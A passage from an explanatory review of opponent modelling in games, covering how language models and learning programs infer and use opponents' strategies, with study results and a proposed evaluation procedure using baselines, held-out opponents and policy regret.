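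The researchers also trained Qwen directly on the opponents' true move probabilities. When the prompt included the opponent's type and settings, the error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. But in a new set of games, leaving out this information raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. The trained model was much better at forecasting a known kind of opponent than at working out which kind it was facing. Leaving the information out of half the training examples reduced the problem, though forecasts of the simplest k-ToM player got worse.

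GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness. It calculated nearly all the move probabilities correctly when Xie and colleagues gave it the exact rules by which an opponent updated its beliefs, but when it had to infer those beliefs from the moves alone, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. When the researchers told it what the opponent expected it to do next, it chose the best move in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36.

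GPT-5.4 could therefore use a correct belief far better than it could infer one. But supplying the belief makes the task much easier, since a hider who expects the seeker to look left will probably hide on the right. The 54 decisions came from recorded games, so they don't show how much GPT-5.4 would have earned in live play. Newer models may also be better at inferring beliefs.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (May 2026) looked for the same weaknesses inside three open models. The researchers trained simple linear formulas, called probes, to read the opponent's strategy from a model's internal activity. The probes were usually more accurate than the model's written answers, but they became less reliable as a game went on. By round 10 of the matrix games, the models' updates matched Bayes' rule less than half as closely as they had at the start.

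The models also made poor use of this information. Best responding to the strategy the probe read would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random play. Adding the probe's reading to the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. This differs from the GPT-5.4 result, perhaps because these models were weaker or because the readings were estimates rather than the opponent's true beliefs.

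Counting the opponent's past moves would have estimated the strategy nearly as well as the probe did, so these models were failing to use easily obtained information. But the opponents in the matrix games had fixed strategies. With a tit-for-tat partner, a model that always defected would get a perfect score on the same measure.

### When a model of the opponent pays

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027; posted in October 2026 ahead of a conference) compared two versions of a learning program that competes for food on a grid, much of which is hidden by walls and fog. One version had an extra component that predicted where the opponent was heading. The opponents were two kinds of forager and a tracker that could see everything and raced to the food nearest the learner.

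The table shows how much more food the version with the model collected on a map with seven pieces of food, in the runs where training was stable. For the last two columns, the researchers switched off the model's predictions after training.

| Opponent | Thick fog | Thin fog | Thick fog, model off | Thin fog, model off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager used in training | +0.64 | +0.41 | −0.47 | −0.07 |
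| Forager new to the learner | +0.31 | +0.52 | −0.37 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | +0.12 | +0.02 | −0.26 | −0.10 |

The model helped against both foragers but made little difference against the tracker. Petran and Edelkamp explain that a forager's goal is a place on the map, which the learner can infer from the forager's movements. The tracker's goal is the learner itself, and the learner already knows where it is going. A player who knew how the tracker responded might have exploited it by luring it away from the food, but the model predicted only destinations.

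When training was unstable, the version with a model of the other player kept an advantage even after the researchers switched off the model's predictions. In those runs, the model had mainly helped the program learn and wasn't needed during play. If the researchers had compared only final scores, they would have wrongly attributed the advantage to predictions made during play.

Each condition had only three training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Switching off the predictions also gave the program an input unlike any in its training, which probably exaggerated the losses.

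### An evaluation procedure

A fair test begins by comparing the program with a baseline designed for a fixed opponent. The baseline counts the other player's moves and plays the best response to their frequencies, and it should have the same information as the program. For forecasts, the baselines are a constant 50% and the frequency of past moves. It also helps to run the full program with its opponent model switched off, or with forecasts from a different match, to check that any advantage comes from the model's predictions.

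Some opponents should be of kinds the designers did not use during development. Suppose the earlier probe is designed to tell tit-for-tat from unconditional cooperation. The observer defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. From round 3 on, the observer always defects if the other player cooperated in round 2, and always cooperates if not. The table shows the points the observer earns in 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma.

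| Opponent | Fixed-opponent baseline | Probe | Best constant move | Policy regret of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 500 | 498 | 500 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 104 | 299 | 300 | 1 |
| Retaliates after two defections in a row | 108 | 114 | 300 | 186 |
| Always defects | 100 | 1 | 100 | 99 |

The probe looks nearly perfect against the two opponents it was designed for. Against the player who is slow to retaliate, it does little better than the baseline, and against the constant defector it does far worse. The held-out opponents also have to be new to every part of the program. In Petran and Edelkamp's test, the second forager was new to the learner, but the opponent model had already been trained on players of that kind.

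Recorded games are useful for comparing forecasts because every model gets the same history, but they can't show what happens when a model's choices change that history. The next step is to have each model predict how the opponent will respond to a strategy the opponent has not yet faced, and then play that strategy in randomly chosen blocks of rounds. When measuring the lasting response, the observer should leave out the first rounds of each block, while the opponent is still adjusting, but still count them towards the payoff.

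Live matches then show whether acting on the model improves the observer's results. The opponents should include some that never adapt, some that learn at different speeds and some that model the observer. For example, in *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) drew opponents for their language-model agents from a mixture of fixed, rule-based and adaptive strategies.

The result of a test can depend on how fast the rival adapts. In the duopoly, the firm that raised its output from 4 to 6 took 15 rounds to come out ahead in total against a rival with a step size of 0.1. It takes 4 rounds when the step size is 0.5 and 71 when it is 0.02. A 50-round test would show the strategy ahead against the first two rivals and behind against the third, although it eventually comes out ahead against all three. Matches should last as long as the interaction the program is meant for, or researchers should report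 results for several match lengths.

Another useful check is to compare early and late payoffs within a match. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) used a simple adaptive program as a baseline over 2,000 hands of several games. In Leduc poker against a near-equilibrium opponent, the program's payoff fell as it gathered more data. Its model ignored how the opponent's moves depended on their cards, so the best response to the model was easy to exploit.

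If the opponents are simulated, the researchers can restart them and calculate policy regret exactly, comparing the program's play with some conditional strategies as well as constant moves. They should also report the program's worst result against any opponent and, in small games, how exploitable its strategy is.

Rounds within a match depend on one another, so the margin of error should come from variation between whole matches. This usually takes more matches than researchers expect. In Xie, Zhao and Wilson's experiment, GPT-5.4 scored 1.7 points more per match as a seeker when asked to write down its forecast before moving, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.2 to +4.5. The experiment used 20 matches under each condition, and narrowing the margin to one point either way would take about eight times as many.
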